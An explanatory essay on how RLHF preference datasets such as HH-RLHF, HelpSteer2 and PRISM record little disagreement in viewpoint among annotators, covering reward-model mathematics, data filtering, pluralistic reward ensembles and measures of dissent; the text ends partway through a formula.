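# How Little Human Preference Datasets Record of Differences in Viewpoint

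## How a preference dataset is made, and where differences between people are lost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to produce responses that people favour. It uses a preference dataset, which is usually made by having people, called annotators, read a prompt and two candidate responses and record which response is better. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice make up a preference pair. The better-known public datasets contain between about ten thousand and a few hundred thousand pairs.

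People differ in the form they want an assistant's answers to take, such as how long they should be, and in the viewpoint they want. Viewpoint here means the values or opinions a response expresses, as distinct from its correctness, detail, tone or format. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. Most preference datasets contain very little information about such differences in viewpoint, though they are the obvious place for a developer who wants to serve both groups to look for it.

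### From a choice to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure as OpenAI used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers sampled several summaries of each post and asked hired labellers which of two was better. They then trained a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, the reward, for any post and summary. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the summarising model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with. The labellers take no part in this last step, so it cannot pick up anything about their preferences that the reward model missed.

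The Bradley-Terry model links choices to rewards. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If the two responses have equal rewards, the probability that A is chosen is 50%. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log Pr(chosen ≻ rejected).

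Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves every prediction unchanged. A property that both responses share can also drop out. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is how religious the response is, with weight w. If A and B are equally secular, w cancels from the difference. If this happens in every pair, no number of choices will reveal w.

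The formula also has no term for the person choosing. When two annotators choose differently on the same pair, the model treats their disagreement as random, as *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) observes, and the fitted reward is some compromise between their preferences.

### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a dataset as a product of three probabilities. In the notation above, with y for the label that marks the winner:

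$$\Pr(x, A, B, y) = \Pr(x) \cdot \Pr(A, B \mid x) \cdot \Pr(y \mid A, B, x)$$

Someone writes a prompt, language models usually generate the candidate responses, and an annotator chooses one. Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it differs between the responses, so that choices could reveal a preference about it. They call a feature an expressed preference if it predicts which response annotators chose.

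The claim that candidate responses vary little in viewpoint concerns Pr(A, B | x), while the claim that annotators' choices depend mostly on helpfulness and length concerns Pr(y | A, B, x). Either could be true without the other. If the responses differed sharply in their values and annotators still picked the longer one, the dataset would contain a measurable preference for that response's values, even though no annotator had meant to express one. If annotators cared a great deal about values but saw only pairs of secular responses, they would have to choose on some other basis, and their choices would look like a preference for detail or tidy formatting. Someone who looks only at the labels cannot tell these situations apart.

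The remedies also differ. Bland candidate responses need to be generated differently, whereas annotators who ignore viewpoint may need other instructions, or may simply not care about it. Researchers can check the responses before annotators choose between them. Testing whether viewpoint affects those choices requires both labels and responses that differ in viewpoint.

The prompts limit how much difference of opinion a dataset can record. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a question about the capital of France with one about whether abortion is wrong. The first will produce little diversity of opinion, whatever the method of sampling or labelling.

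### Six datasets compared

The table covers six public datasets that recur in research on this subject. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built. OpenAI made the Reddit TL;DR summaries dataset, NVIDIA made HelpSteer2, and a team led from Oxford made PRISM. Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment at Meta. The MultiPref figures come from *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward modelling paper that uses the dataset.

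| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Annotators per prompt | Source of responses | Individual labels public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 1 | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | No annotator identifiers |
| Reddit TL;DR | 64,832 | At least 21 | Usually 1 | OpenAI models at several stages of training; Reddit users | Yes, with identifiers |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | About 1,000 | 3 to 5, with 3 kept | NVIDIA models 86%, Mixtral 8%, human writers 6% | Only averages at first; individual ratings later |
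| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | 4 | Language models | Yes |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1 | 21 models from several developers | Yes, with a profile of each person |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Mainly one model, with a prompt asking for varied responses | Yes |

The 115 for HH-RLHF is probably not a full headcount, because it matches the count of general workers in Anthropic's demographic survey, which lists a further 28 "select" workers separately. The 21 for the Reddit data are only those who answered a voluntary survey. HelpSteer2 annotators originally scored each response on its own, and NVIDIA later released their direct choices between the two responses. A PRISM "comparison" is one message from a participant together with all the responses to it.

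Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to record disagreement. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, and first asked them about their background and what they wanted from a language model. Each participant then held about six live conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and at each later turn the participant rated two responses from that model, which tended to be more alike. The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as a good response, and they told the models to stay within 50 words so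 that length would not sway the ratings.

The opening survey suggests that viewpoint might be hard to find even in data like these because some people do not much want an assistant that shares their values. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average was only 54 for whether a model should reflect their own values, and the answers spread widely on both sides.

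PRISM's sample leans white, Western and educated. Participants wrote their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same pair, and disagreement between them can appear only as a pattern across many conversations. The median participant supplied 19 comparisons, which is not much evidence of a person's values.

### Annotators, instructions and candidates

The older datasets draw on narrower pools of people. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic recruited US workers with a "master" qualification on the crowdwork site MTurk, and others from the freelancing site Upwork. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Of the 115 general workers surveyed, 94 described themselves as white.

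OpenAI trained its labellers to match its researchers' judgments, monitored how well they did so, and dismissed those who did worst at it. On a test subset, the labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This met the project's aim, which was to have labellers apply the researchers' idea of a good summary, so the labels reveal rather little about the labellers' own tastes.

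Instructions to labellers also reduce the differences that a dataset records. OpenAI's labellers judged summaries by a list of criteria (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style), with more weight on those near the top. Chen and colleagues argue that such a strict rubric "essentially crowdsources the criteria given under the rubric" and fails to elicit what people prefer. They cite Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated images, where different users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs that more than one of them had labelled. The argument is convincing for the summaries, but the Pick-a-Pic figure is weaker support because agreement that high could also mean that most pairs had an obvious winner.

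For HH-RLHF, by contrast, Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" for crowdworkers to interpret, and the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Looser instructions may well preserve more disagreement, though the tasks are too different for a clean comparison. Even so, workers were asked to choose the more helpful and honest response or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The longer guidance included warnings against invented facts, fake web links and idle chatter. Annotators with strong views on religion or taxation had no particular reason to apply them.

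Annotators for HelpSteer2 scored responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not on viewpoint. Helpfulness scores correlated strongly with correctness (0.94) but barely with verbosity (0.06), so the preference for longer responses is not equally strong in every dataset.

The candidate responses may also differ little in viewpoint. Two summaries of one Reddit post, each under 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), are supposed to convey what the poster wrote, so a summary that expressed a different opinion would be a bad one. In HH-RLHF, the two responses often came from the same model. NVIDIA always took its two responses from different sources and varied the size and training of its models to increase diversity, but a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 340 billion are likely to differ more in competence than in values. Community Alignment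 instead asked a model to write several candidates together and make them represent diverse values, because responses generated independently had seldom covered the range of values people hold.

### Votes and deletions

In most of these datasets, only one person judged each pair, so there are no votes to combine. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per pair so they could cover more comparisons, even though the most common answer among three labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeller. Single-label data includes the choices of a minority but doesn't identify them as minority choices. If the dataset also lacks annotator identifiers, as HH-RLHF does, researchers can't later group the choices by person.

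When developers collect several labels for the same item, they tend to merge them before training. MultiPref has four labels per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, and its official label is the majority vote. In that label, a three-to-one split looks the same as a unanimous vote. The first release of HelpSteer2 contained only average scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), and NVIDIA added the individual ratings in an update.

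HelpSteer2 is also the clearest case of a dataset discarding disagreement between annotators. Three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more annotators rated the response. NVIDIA then kept the three ratings closest to one another. If even those differed by more than two points, it dropped the sample, which removed about 10% of samples. Across all stages, quality checks removed about half of all annotations.

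In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) filtered the direct choices more heavily. Annotators chose on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team again kept the three closest answers for each pair and dropped 10% of pairs because the answers were too spread out. They dropped another 22% because the average rounded to zero, as it does when two people slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw answers to 0.878 after filtering, as measured by a version of Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

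Suppose five annotators answer −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3. Under the rule, the three closest answers are 2, 2 and 3, with a spread of one, so the pair stays in the dataset with the label "the second response is better". The training data don't record that two of the five annotators preferred the first response with some conviction.

One reason for this kind of filtering is that some disagreement comes from carelessness or misread instructions, and a reward model cannot learn much from labels that are close to random. Wang and colleagues also recognized that differences can reflect individual preference, which is partly why they set the two-point threshold for HelpSteer2. But Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help.

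Restoring the deleted pairs would not recover many missing viewpoints. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements between annotators to several causes, including length, format, personal taste and the handling of refusals, and such disagreements probably account for much of what the filters remove.

### Current practice in the laboratories

Much less is public about the data behind commercial models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, reports on major models almost entirely stopped describing who the annotators were or how they were trained.

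In the usual arrangement, as Lambert describes it, a laboratory contracts with a data vendor such as Scale AI, and the two agree on long instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. The vendor's professional workforce delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, using the first weeks for calibration. A small contract costs around $500,000. If Chen and colleagues are right about rubrics, detailed instructions followed by weeks of calibration should leave little individual variation in the labels. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users, for example by showing two answers side by side in a chat product. Those users work without a rubric, but their choices may go into training or only into evaluation, depending on the product.

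Developers also prefer to compare responses from the model they are training or from closely related models, because such data work better in RLHF, according to Lambert. The two responses are therefore likely to share the same tendencies.

A growing share of preference labeling involves no human choice. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and had a language model judge harmlessness. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, takes its ratings from GPT-4. For mathematics, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one automatically. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data because of the cost. A single model that judges every pair is in effect one annotator, unless its developers prompt it to judge from several standpoints. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown.

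## What one reward function learns from people who disagree

Fitting a single reward model to everyone's choices amounts to assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the preference uniformity assumption. For two responses A and B to a prompt x, it states that

$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x, u) = \Pr(A \succ B \mid x) \quad \text{for every user } u$$

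Under this assumption, two people can still choose differently, just as two tosses of the same coin can land differently. But it rules out one person tending to choose A while the other tends to choose B. Li and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for preferences that most people share, such as those for factual and safe answers, but not where tastes differ.

### A population split 70 to 30

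Suppose people judge a response only by how detailed it is and whether it expresses a religious viewpoint. Everyone gives detail a weight of +1, but 70% of people give the religious viewpoint a weight of +2 and the other 30% give it −2. Each person chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own weights, and the dataset records the choices but not who made them.

Take the pairs that differ only in viewpoint. People in the majority choose the religious response about 88% of the time, and people in the minority about 12% of the time. The pooled rate is

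$$0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119 \approx 0.652$$

A single Bradley-Terry reward reproduces this rate if the weight on viewpoint is log(0.652/0.348), or about 0.63. Nobody in the population has a weight near that. With a 50/50 split, the pooled rate is 50% and the fitted weight is 0, the same as if nobody cared about religion.

On pairs that differ only in detail, each person chooses the more detailed response about 73% of the time, so the fit recovers the correct weight of +1. Detail therefore gets more weight than viewpoint, although every person cares twice as much about viewpoint. The fitted reward ranks a detailed secular reply above a brief religious one, although 70% of people prefer the brief religious one.

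Even the weight on detail is accurate only because each of these pairs differs in just one feature. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no single Bradley-Terry model can represent a mixture of different ones. Suppose every pair in the example differs in both features. People then choose the more detailed response about 75% of the time when it is also the religious one, and about 47% of the time when it is the secular one. The weights that fit these rates are 0.49 for detail and 0.59 for viewpoint, so disagreement about religion has halved the weight on detail, even though everyone agreed about detail.

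The pooled rate is less accurate for the minority than for the majority. In the original example, the pooled rate of 65% is 23 percentage points from the majority's true rate and 53 points from the minority's. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller group is always further from the pooled rate, and that its distance grows as the majority grows. With a 90/10 split, the gap is 8 points for the majority and 69 for the minority.

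Li and colleagues describe the fitted reward as equivalent to majority voting. Strictly, the reward still contains the 35% of choices that went the other way, and most of the damage comes in the reinforcement learning step. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives what the best possible policy (the trained model's distribution over responses) looks like when a share p of choices favours a response:

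$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, in practice this training raises the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power. If the starting model gave the religious and the secular reply equally often, the 10th power turns a 65–35 split into odds of about 540 to 1.

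Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, make the same criticism with the example of one group that wants detailed answers and another that wants concise ones. They propose a personalised reward model, whose scores depend on the user.

### When no pair contains the contrast

A dataset also fails to record preferences about viewpoint if the two responses in every pair share the same viewpoint, and no reward model can repair this. The weight on viewpoint cancels when the responses are compared, so the recorded choices are equally probable whether that weight is −2, 0.63 or 50. Collecting more labels on such pairs, from the same annotators or new ones, does not help. Neither does giving each person a separate weight, because those weights cancel too.

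A fitted reward model will still score a religious reply. But the score will depend on the underlying language model and on whatever else religious replies tend to have in common, such as a warmer tone, and not on anyone's choices about religion.

A missing contrast can produce a fitted weight close to zero, just as a 50/50 split can, and in both cases a developer might conclude that people are indifferent. Grouping the choices by person would reveal two camps in an even split, but it can't reveal them when the contrast is missing, because people never chose between responses that differed in that way. Zhang and colleagues compare the missing contrast to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey.

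Most real datasets probably lie somewhere between these extremes, with a few pairs that differ in viewpoint. The standard error of the fitted weight is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)), where n counts only those pairs. If they make up 1% of 10,000 pairs, n is 100 and the standard error is about 0.21, which is small enough to distinguish a weight of 0.63 from zero. But the median PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, so even if one in twenty involved a contrast in viewpoint, that person would make about one relevant choice. As such contrasts become scarcer, individual preferences therefore become impossible to learn long before the average does.

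### Borda count and the strongly affected minority

With three or more responses to a prompt, one set of rewards usually cannot match the vote share on every pair, so the fit has to compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the compromise is. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a reward fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a name borrowed from a voting rule:

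$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of possible responses and p(a, b) is the share of the population that chooses a over b. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who choose it over an alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the responses. It holds because, at the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals its actual number of wins. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the responses with higher rewards are those that won more often.

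Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students in the United States apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of utility by seeing the information and 20% gain ten, for an average gain of 1.2 units. If people always choose the response they prefer, the information loses 80% of its comparisons, and training will remove it. If their choices are noisy, as in the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons partly reflect how strongly people feel, because people choose more consistently when they care more. The information still loses about 58% of the time, because nobody can favour a response more than 100% of the time, however much they gain from it.

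Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling avoids this problem if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, because the Borda ranking then agrees with the ranking by average utility. The grant example violates this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many it receives. They do not think that giving full weight to strong feelings would always be better, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

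One test of the effect of hidden context used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the unsafe response above the safe one for 4% of jailbreaks. The figure was 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25% for one trained on both. This is good evidence that a single reward blends conflicting criteria in practice, though the conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two viewpoints.

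Borda count also depends on which other responses the developer happened to include. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups and three responses. One group's rewards for the responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. It also has the highest Borda count if the third response makes up 2% of the sample, but at 4% the first response overtakes it, even though neither group's rewards have changed. Collecting more data would not prevent this. They then applied the same calculation to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses. Changing the mix of options could alter the ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136.

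Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much real users can lose when a developer optimises for the "mythical" user whom the fitted reward describes. They measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained model delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities multiplied by a constant k. No method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below roughly k/2. At k = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but in the least favourable population users would get only about 40% of the average utility they could have had. For RLHF with a limit on drift from the starting model, worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k, and it is unbounded if the developer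 draws the two responses being compared in a correlated way.

These are worst cases and don't show what happens in a typical population. The last one still raises a concern for Community Alignment, where one model writes the candidates together so that they will differ. Such candidates make more preferences measurable, but a single reward learned from them could still misrepresent a divided population.

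### Keeping disagreement without names

At least three populations could produce the 65% in the example. In one, 70% of people have a weight of +2 and 30% a weight of −2. In another, everyone has a weight of 0.63. In a third, 65% of people always choose the religious response and 35% never do. If the pairs differ only in viewpoint and the choices are anonymous, nobody can tell these populations apart.

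Researchers differ on how general this problem is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that mixtures are not identifiable in general, but that with exactly two groups and at least five items, all compared with one another, the data determine the groups in all but exceptional cases. The example suggests that varied comparisons provide some evidence of the split. If everyone had a weight of 0.63, people would choose a response that was both religious and more detailed about 84% of the time, whereas in the divided population they choose it 75% of the time.

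That helps little with most preference datasets, which offer two responses per prompt rather than five. The number of groups is also unknown, and *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) warns that guessing it wrongly introduces additional errors.

A second label from the same person helps more. Suppose each person judges two pairs of responses that differ only in viewpoint. In the divided population, about 55% choose the religious response both times. If everyone had a weight of 0.63, only about 43% would. Shirali and colleagues use repeated choices by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary, without knowing anything else about the annotators.

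Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, take a different approach. They accept that infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same vote shares, and they try to preserve the shares themselves. They replace the single reward function with a small ensemble of functions r₁ to r_k, with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to one. Each function backs whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble's vote for A over B is

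$$\hat{p}(x, A, B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)]$$

An ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this figure matches the share of annotators who prefer A, for every pair. In practice the aim is a small average squared error. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble of on the order of 1/ε functions is enough to reach an error of ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable even for a single prompt, so they add functions one at a time, fitting each to the error left by the earlier ones. The method needs several labels per pair, but no annotator identifiers.

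On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM (whose "annotators" are models), ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function that always picks one winner. This is a weak baseline, because such a function treats a 65–35 split as 100–0, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward can already predict 65%. The greater advantage of an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate policy on each function, so the preferences of the 35% are not lost in reinforcement learning. The experiments did not include this training. Instead, each function ranked 100 responses to a prompt, and the rankings differed within each ensemble, though least for the Reddit summaries.

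A calibrated ensemble of reward functions cannot show what any particular person wants. Suppose half of annotators prefer a religious reply to one prompt, and half prefer a low-tax argument in reply to another. An ensemble with one religious, low-tax function and one secular, high-tax function matches both shares perfectly, but so does an ensemble with one religious, high-tax function and one secular, low-tax function. Calibration checks each pair of replies separately, so it cannot show which opinions go together in the same person. It also checks only pairs that the starting model produces. If all of those are secular, an ensemble can be perfectly calibrated without containing any information about religion.

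Learning which opinions go together requires a dataset that identifies its annotators and has enough labels from each. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compares ensembles with and without annotator identities on subjective labelling tasks. Assigning ensemble members to particular annotators improved results on one measure where each annotator had labelled many items. It did not help on a dataset with 670 annotators and patchy coverage, which more closely resembles most preference data.

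### One policy or many

How much these failures matter depends on whether a model should fit each person's preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that it should. Training on pooled choices serves an average user who may not exist. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. Gârbacea thinks personalisation would help such people without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text generation, but those gains concern how well a model adapts to a user's past material, so they are only indirect evidence about viewpoint.

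Defenders of a common policy can point out that many people already seem satisfied with existing models. Gârbacea replies, fairly, that these people have never had a personalised model to compare. But PRISM participants were divided on whether a model should reflect their values, so a personalised model may first have to learn whether its user wants it to agree with them.

The objection about shared standards is more serious. If everyone's model behaves differently, auditors and regulators will find it harder to hold developers to account. Shirali and colleagues also acknowledge that a widely shared notion of truth or safety may sometimes matter more than individual preference. Gârbacea's answer is to let tone, length and format vary freely but keep factual accuracy, safety information and protection of third parties the same for everyone. Value-laden topics, where viewpoints differ, fall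 in between, and Gârbacea would allow personalisation there only with transparency, user control and active constraints.

Someone also has to set the limits on a personalised model. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that a reward model turns some people's sensibilities into a universal measure of alignment, much as a standard language presents the usage of dominant groups as simply correct. Applying one policy to everyone does not make it legitimate, but the limits on a personalised model face the same challenge. Gârbacea proposes settling those limits through open deliberation whose results people can contest. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, similarly ask whose principles go into written constitutions for AI models and what happens when those principles conflict.

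Personalisation also risks creating echo chambers. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that it may make a model both more persuasive and more likely to drift towards its user's stance, which at scale could erode the diversity of opinion it was meant to respect. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason. Gârbacea responds that pooled training narrows opinion too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models raised the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. Gârbacea would also require personalised models to expose people to a range of views. The first point shows that a single policy for all users has drawbacks too, but not that the proposed requirement would work.

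Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is weaker. A model that represents a person's values in detail can also predict which arguments will persuade them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which reports better alignment for people with a wide range of values, concedes that no change of method can separate this persuasive potential from personalisation. Gârbacea counters that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation. That uses the word too broadly, because a uniform model does not exploit information about an individual's weaknesses.

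The two aims overlap more than the argument suggests. Shirali and colleagues favour a single policy that maximises the average of people's rewards, and they suggest that learning personal rewards first and then averaging them may be the practical way to find it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes fitting a reward model to each annotator and using a selection of these models as a jury. Under either scheme, a minority influences the common policy only if its members' choices reveal what they want, which requires some of the responses they compare to differ in viewpoint.

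## Measures of diversity, applied to a small example

A developer who wants to know whether a dataset could reveal a minority's preferences can start by measuring how much its annotators disagree. Researchers do this in several ways, and a small example shows how the simplest ones work. Suppose five annotators judge the same four pairs. In the table, "M" marks a choice that matches the majority and "D" marks a dissent.

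| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | M | M | M | M | M | 5–0 |
| Pair 2 | M | M | M | M | D | 4–1 |
| Pair 3 | M | M | M | D | D | 3–2 |
| Pair 4 | M | M | M | M | M | 5–0 |

### Counting dissent

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the divergence rate as the share of pairs on which any annotators disagree. Here they disagree on pairs 2 and 3, so the rate is 50%. The paper also counts highly contested pairs, on which at least 30% of annotators dissent from the majority. Pair 2 has 20% dissent and pair 3 has 40%, so only pair 3 qualifies, and the share of highly contested pairs is 25%. Both measures require several labels per pair, so they can't be calculated for datasets such as HH-RLHF and PRISM.

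Majority-vote accuracy is the share of one annotator's choices that match the majority choice, so it also requires annotator identifiers. It is 100% for the first three annotators, 75% for the fourth and 50% for the fifth. Dong and colleagues classify anyone below 50% as a minority user, so the fifth annotator does not quite qualify.

An impersonal model, meaning one that makes the same prediction for everybody, does best by always predicting the majority choice. It then matches 5 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 17 of the 20 choices, or 85%.

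These figures depend on the number of annotators. Suppose each annotator independently has a 10% chance of picking the less popular response. The divergence rate would be 27% with three annotators, 41% with five and 65% with ten, even though the annotators are no more divided. The 30% threshold has a similar problem, because with three annotators every split is 2–1, which counts as highly contested.

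Annotators also help form the majority they are compared with, so even five people tossing coins would each match the majority about 69% of the time. With three annotators and a majority on every item, average agreement with the majority cannot fall below 67%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that the majority label of three annotators matched individuals' own labels 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. These figures imply that all three agreed on only about 39% of the items for harmlessness and 30% for helpfulness.

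### The measures on three datasets

Dong and colleagues applied these measures to one dataset of human choices and two synthetic ones.

| Dataset | Samples | Annotators | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Majority-vote accuracy | Consistency of each annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 179,000 | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 | Unknown |
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 | Perfect by design |
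| PersonalLLM | 333,000 | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 | Perfect by design |

The TL;DR row covers only the five most active labellers. If all five judged every pair in the count, 22% of pairs split 4–1 and 27% split 3–2. An impersonal model could then match at most about 85% of their choices, much as in the small example, which leaves little for a personalised model to add. OpenAI also trained these labellers, which probably raised their agreement.

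The simulated users in P-SOUPS were deliberately given opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The dataset therefore scores close to the maximum on both measures of dissent, even though it contains no designed disagreement about values. Its majority-vote accuracies are also hard to interpret. When a population divides evenly into two camps, each person matches the majority about half the time, as would people in a large group choosing at random. Dong and colleagues therefore read the scores as a sign of either conflict or noise. Because the simulated users are perfectly consistent, the cause here must be conflict, but with human annotators this measure alone could not distinguish the two.

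In PersonalLLM, one of the eight users has a majority-vote accuracy of 0.33. That user disagrees with the majority on 67% of pairs, which makes those pairs contested even if the other seven users agree. This outlier therefore accounts for much of the 87% divergence rate and explains how the rate can be so high when only 16% of pairs are highly contested.

### Room for personalisation

Dissent is useful to a personalised model only if it recurs. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the accuracy of the best impersonal model and people's consistency with themselves. In the small example, this gap is at most 15 percentage points, because an impersonal model already gets 17 of the 20 choices right. A personalised model could in principle capture the other three if annotators 4 and 5 would make the same choices again, but it has nothing to learn from them if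 they were slips. One label per person per pair is not enough to tell which is the case.

Consistency is rarely known because developers seldom ask anyone the same question twice. Most widely used datasets lack repeated items, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026). It says developers would need to repeat items in separate sessions, reword prompts without changing their meaning, randomize the order of responses, and include several items that bear on the same value. Dong and colleagues could enter only a question mark for the consistency of TL;DR. They suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, but that figure comes from a reliability coefficient used in psychological testing, which is not on the same scale as the share of choices people repeat when asked again.

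*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a rare exception. Ten participants judged pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases where they had originally called that reply much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons were about whether a reply should use personal information about the user, so the result may not apply to other choices.

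A repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that 68% is the most a personalised model could achieve. Someone who picks their favoured response with probability q repeats a two-way choice with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

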